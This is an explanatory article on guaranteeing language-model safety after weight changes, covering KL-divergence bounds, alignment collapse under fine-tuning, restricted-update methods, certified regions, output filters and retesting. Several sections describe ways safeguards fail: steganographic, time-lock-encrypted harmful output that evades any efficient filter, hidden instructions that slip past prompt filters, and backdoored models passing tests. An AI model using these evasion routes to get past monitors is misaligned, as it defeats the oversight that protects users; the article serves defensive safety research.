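No useful requirement on a model's behaviour survives every change to the weights, but a developer may not need protection against all of them. The developer can allow only limited changes, check each answer before a user sees it, or test each altered model as if it were new.

### Keeping the answers close to the original's

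A developer can require a changed model to answer much as the original did. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives answer y to a prompt with probability P(y) and the changed model does so with probability Q(y), the divergence is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} ,$$

which is zero when the two models agree on every probability. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on how far the probability of any set S of answers can move:

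$$|Q(S) - P(S)| \;\le\; \sqrt{D(P\,\|\,Q)/2} .$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the KL divergence between the original and changed models is 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, the two rates differ by at most the square root of half the divergence, which is 0.1, so the changed model gives a harmful answer at most 11% of the time. The same limit holds for averages over a fixed distribution of prompts. Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events, and an exact calculation for this case gives a maximum of about 4.4%.

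The divergence has to be measured over whole answers. Developers often measure it per token, and the values for successive tokens add up. A divergence of 0.02 per token comes to 4 for an answer of 200 tokens, which would allow a harmful rate of 98%. The developer also has to keep measuring from the original model, because the changes allowed in successive updates add up. If each of ten updates stays within 0.02 of the previous version over a whole answer, Pinsker's inequality allows the harmful rate to rise by another ten percentage points each time, and soon guarantees nothing.

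Average divergence can also be small even when behaviour changes a lot on some prompts. With an average of 0.02, one prompt in 50 could have a divergence of 1 while the rest stayed the same, and the harmful rate on those prompts could rise from 1% to 65%. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly proves that a model can stay within a limit on average safety loss while getting worse on a substantial share of safety prompts.

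Limiting how far the weights move is easier than limiting the answers, but it guarantees less. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) bounds the change in the unsafe rate by a constant times the distance the weights have moved. The constant may be large, and the experiments did not estimate it. The bound limits improvement as much as decline, so the paper calls it "not a safety certificate". *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) bounds the change in a model's refusal rate by a constant times the square root of a training penalty, much like Pinsker's inequality. The penalty is tied to a group of components that seem to produce refusals, and only experiments can show whether they do.

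### Why the choice of prompts matters

Someone who fine-tunes a chatbot into a maths tutor may keep its answers to maths questions very close to the original's, but this guarantees nothing about how it answers a request for help with a crime. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers on a set of safety prompts, and assume that the original model's probabilities are ideal. The loss of safety after fine-tuning then equals the average KL divergence between the two models on the safety prompts, whatever the divergence is on the fine-tuning data.

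For a small change Δθ in the weights, this loss is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta ,$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the answers to safety prompts respond to a move in each direction. Suppose that only 10 directions out of a billion matter for safety. A random change would on average put one part in 100 million of its squared length into them, and safety would barely suffer. Fine-tuning on harmless data often does far more damage than this. Springer and colleagues propose an explanation with three conditions:

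- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Safety depends almost entirely on a few directions, and the answers respond strongly to movement along them.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At first, fine-tuning moves the weights almost at right angles to those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the direction of training turns towards the sensitive directions.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the mechanism. Both start at zero, the loss of safety is b²/2, and fine-tuning reduces the error −a + ab. At the start, this error has no slope in b, so training moves only a. As a grows, the slope in b becomes positive, and training pushes b below zero. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about −t²/2, so the loss of safety is about t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

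Springer and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth for models in general, at a rate that depends on the sensitivity and the strength of the coupling. They treat training as a smooth path with infinitely small steps, and the law covers only the early part of that path. In an appendix, they replace the assumption that the original model is ideal with a weaker one about how safety declines near the starting weights. They also allow the sensitive directions to turn during training, if the coupling outweighs the turning.

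The proof has a gap because it subtracts an error term that may grow like t³. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the law does not follow unless this error stays small. The error is zero in the two-weight model. The paper's claim that alignment loss is inevitable therefore depends on the error staying small as well as on the three conditions.

The experiments support parts of the theory but do not test the growth law. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to estimate the Fisher matrix for separate parts of each model, and found that a few directions dominated. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for four of the datasets.

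| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

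They state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama runs with LoRA scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 before fine-tuning. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights. They also calculated how far each change in the weights lay along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, except for 100 everyday instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety. With LoRA there was no clear relationship. Measuring the coupling itself would have taken too much computation, so nobody knows whether these models met the third condition.

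Guo and colleagues also found that safety depends on few directions, but their measurements complicate the claim that answers are highly sensitive to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training lowered the peak sensitivity of refusals about a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised that peak elevenfold in part of the last layer. Fine-tuning may therefore cause some of the high sensitivity, even if some exists beforehand.

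### Methods that restrict the update

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, restrict each training step. Their method calculates one direction that would improve the customer's task and another that would keep the model close to the original on safety prompts, as measured by KL divergence. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the first that opposes the second:

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}} .$$

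SafeGrad then adds the safety direction and takes the step. In one test, Google's Gemma 3 4B was fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up between 5% and 25% of the data. The model gave unsafe answers to 49% of harmful requests on average after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 4% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. Ten safety prompts were enough for most of the benefit, but the method used nearly four times as much computing, measured as memory multiplied by time.

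Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, set the restriction before training starts. They use about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies to identify the patterns of internal activity that matter most for refusing. A frozen module then removes those patterns from what the new LoRA weights add. Llama 2 7B gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning on everyday instructions. After fine-tuning, 23.7% of its answers were unsafe with ordinary LoRA and 3.5% with the frozen module. The test prompts came from the same collection as the prompts used to build the module, so the module may work less well on other kinds of request.

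Springer and colleagues argue that a restriction based on the starting weights becomes outdated as the weights change. This objection applies directly to the frozen module, but only partly to SafeGrad, which recalculates both directions at every step. Neither method puts a proven limit on the rate of harmful outputs.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do prove a limit. They look for a region T of weight settings that contains the original model and in which every model meets the requirement. If training ends outside T, the developer moves the weights to a nearby point inside it. The updated model therefore still meets the requirement, even if the training data is harmful.

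To find such a region, the method gives each weight an interval and calculates the worst score that any combination of weights in those intervals could get on a set of test examples. It widens the intervals as far as it can while the worst score stays acceptable. Each calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. But the uncertainty grows from layer to layer, so in a deep network the method may have to allow almost no change to the early layers. The experiments used small image classifiers and text classifiers built on language models, which are much easier to certify than a chatbot that writes long answers.

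All these methods depend on the cooperation of whoever trains the model. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can impose them, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without them.

### Filtering the answers

A company that runs a model for its users can also put a fixed filter on the model's output. Let B be a set of banned answers that a program can recognise, such as all texts containing one of the company's passwords. The filter replaces every answer in B with a refusal and passes on the rest. Users then never receive an answer in B, however the model's weights are changed.

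This is consistent with the closure result, which makes an exception for requirements that every possible model meets. With the filter in place, every setting of the weights satisfies the ban on B, including settings that would be dangerous without the filter. But the filter does not make the remaining answers good. If fine-tuning makes a medical chatbot stop warning people about drug interactions, the filter will not catch the omission, because the answers contain no banned text.

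In private training the protection comes before the change to the weights, and with a filter it comes after:

$$\text{private records} \to \text{noisy training} \to \theta \to \text{changed weights}$$

$$\text{changed weights} \to \text{answer} \to \text{filter} \to \text{user}$$

Noise added early can protect records because no later step can recover what it hid without going back to the records. A filter on users' requests also acts before the model answers, but a changed model could respond harmfully to a request that the filter was right to allow. A filter on answers avoids this problem because it checks whatever the changed model produces.

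Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the filter but not the noise, because the noise is not a separate part of the model. The training program added random numbers at each step, and the developer published only the final weights. Removing the effect of the noise would require other information about the private records or the random numbers. Training a model to act as its own filter does not help, because fine-tuning can change that behaviour too.

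### What a filter cannot recognise

Many chatbot filters are themselves trained models and make mistakes. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and the filter catches 99% of those. Then one answer in 10,000 is harmful and reaches a user. If fine-tuning raises the harmful share to 75% and the filter still catches 99%, 75 answers in 10,000 are harmful and reach a user. But the filter's success rate was measured on the original chatbot's answers. If the fine-tuned chatbot writes harmful answers in a code that the filter cannot read, nearly all of them may get through.

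Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some harmful answers would escape every efficient filter if time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. In one example, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats these steps on the result many times. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to skip most of the work.

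A language model normally makes a random choice for each token. In the construction, the bits of an encrypted message replace the randomness behind those choices, and a time-lock puzzle hides the key. No efficient filter can distinguish the resulting text from the model's ordinary output, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Someone who recovered the bits and solved the puzzle could read the message.

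The theorem also assumes a judge of harm that can solve the puzzle but that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Ball and colleagues interpret this judge as the world itself, where the harm from a business plan, for example, may be hard to foresee. They prove that for any ordinary model, there is some altered model and some such judge for which filtering fails, but they do not show that fine-tuning is likely to produce such a model.

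Their theorem supports the claim that no efficient filter works for every model and every kind of harm, which is narrower than their conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe. They acknowledge that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. But a guarantee against every update would have to cover one that replaces the original model with the model they construct. A fixed filter can therefore guarantee that it blocks the answers it recognises, but not the absence of harm in general.

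They also prove a limit on prompt filters, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. For some models, if the filter runs much faster than the model, an attacker can hide an instruction in an innocent-looking prompt that the model has time to decode but the filter does not.

### Testing each new version

A developer can also test the altered model directly. Suppose it gives no harmful answer to 299 prompts drawn independently from the distribution that matters. A model with a harmful rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This assumes that the judge of the answers makes no mistakes. The developer does not need to know how the model was trained.

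A test result covers only the weights that the developer tested, used with the same settings. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised one model's rate of unsafe answers from zero to 86%. The first result may have been accurate for the original weights, but it did not cover the fine-tuned ones. A copy of a model with rounded weights needs its own test for the same reason.

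Testing many versions makes a pass less informative. If a developer makes 20 versions, each with a harmful rate of exactly 1%, and tests each on a fresh set of 299 prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who releases the first version to pass should therefore test it again on new prompts.

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds retesting into a fine-tuning service. The service trains on the customer's data and releases the model if it passes a safety test. If the model fails, the service estimates how much each example weakened safety, removes the worst ones, trains again from the original weights and repeats the test. If no attempt passes both the safety test and a usefulness test, the service rejects the request. The released models gave harmful answers less than 6% of the time, and one round of filtering was usually enough, so repeated attempts probably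 did little to inflate the results.

Hu and colleagues assume that the safety test measures alignment accurately, and they exclude backdoors and harmful behaviour hidden in ciphers. A model with a backdoor can pass any test that does not include its trigger phrase.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that full retesting is often impractical because of cost, delay, or lack of access to the training data. A limit on KL divergence avoids little of this work, since measuring the divergence on safety prompts requires running the new model on them. With a certified region, the earlier proof already covers every model in the region, so those models don't need retesting. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also note that the US Food and Drug Administration allows planned updates to some medical systems if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe.

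A regulator or a company can require a new test before accepting an altered model. When the weights are published, whoever alters the model usually decides whether to retest it, and someone who fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals has little reason to test whether it still refuses.
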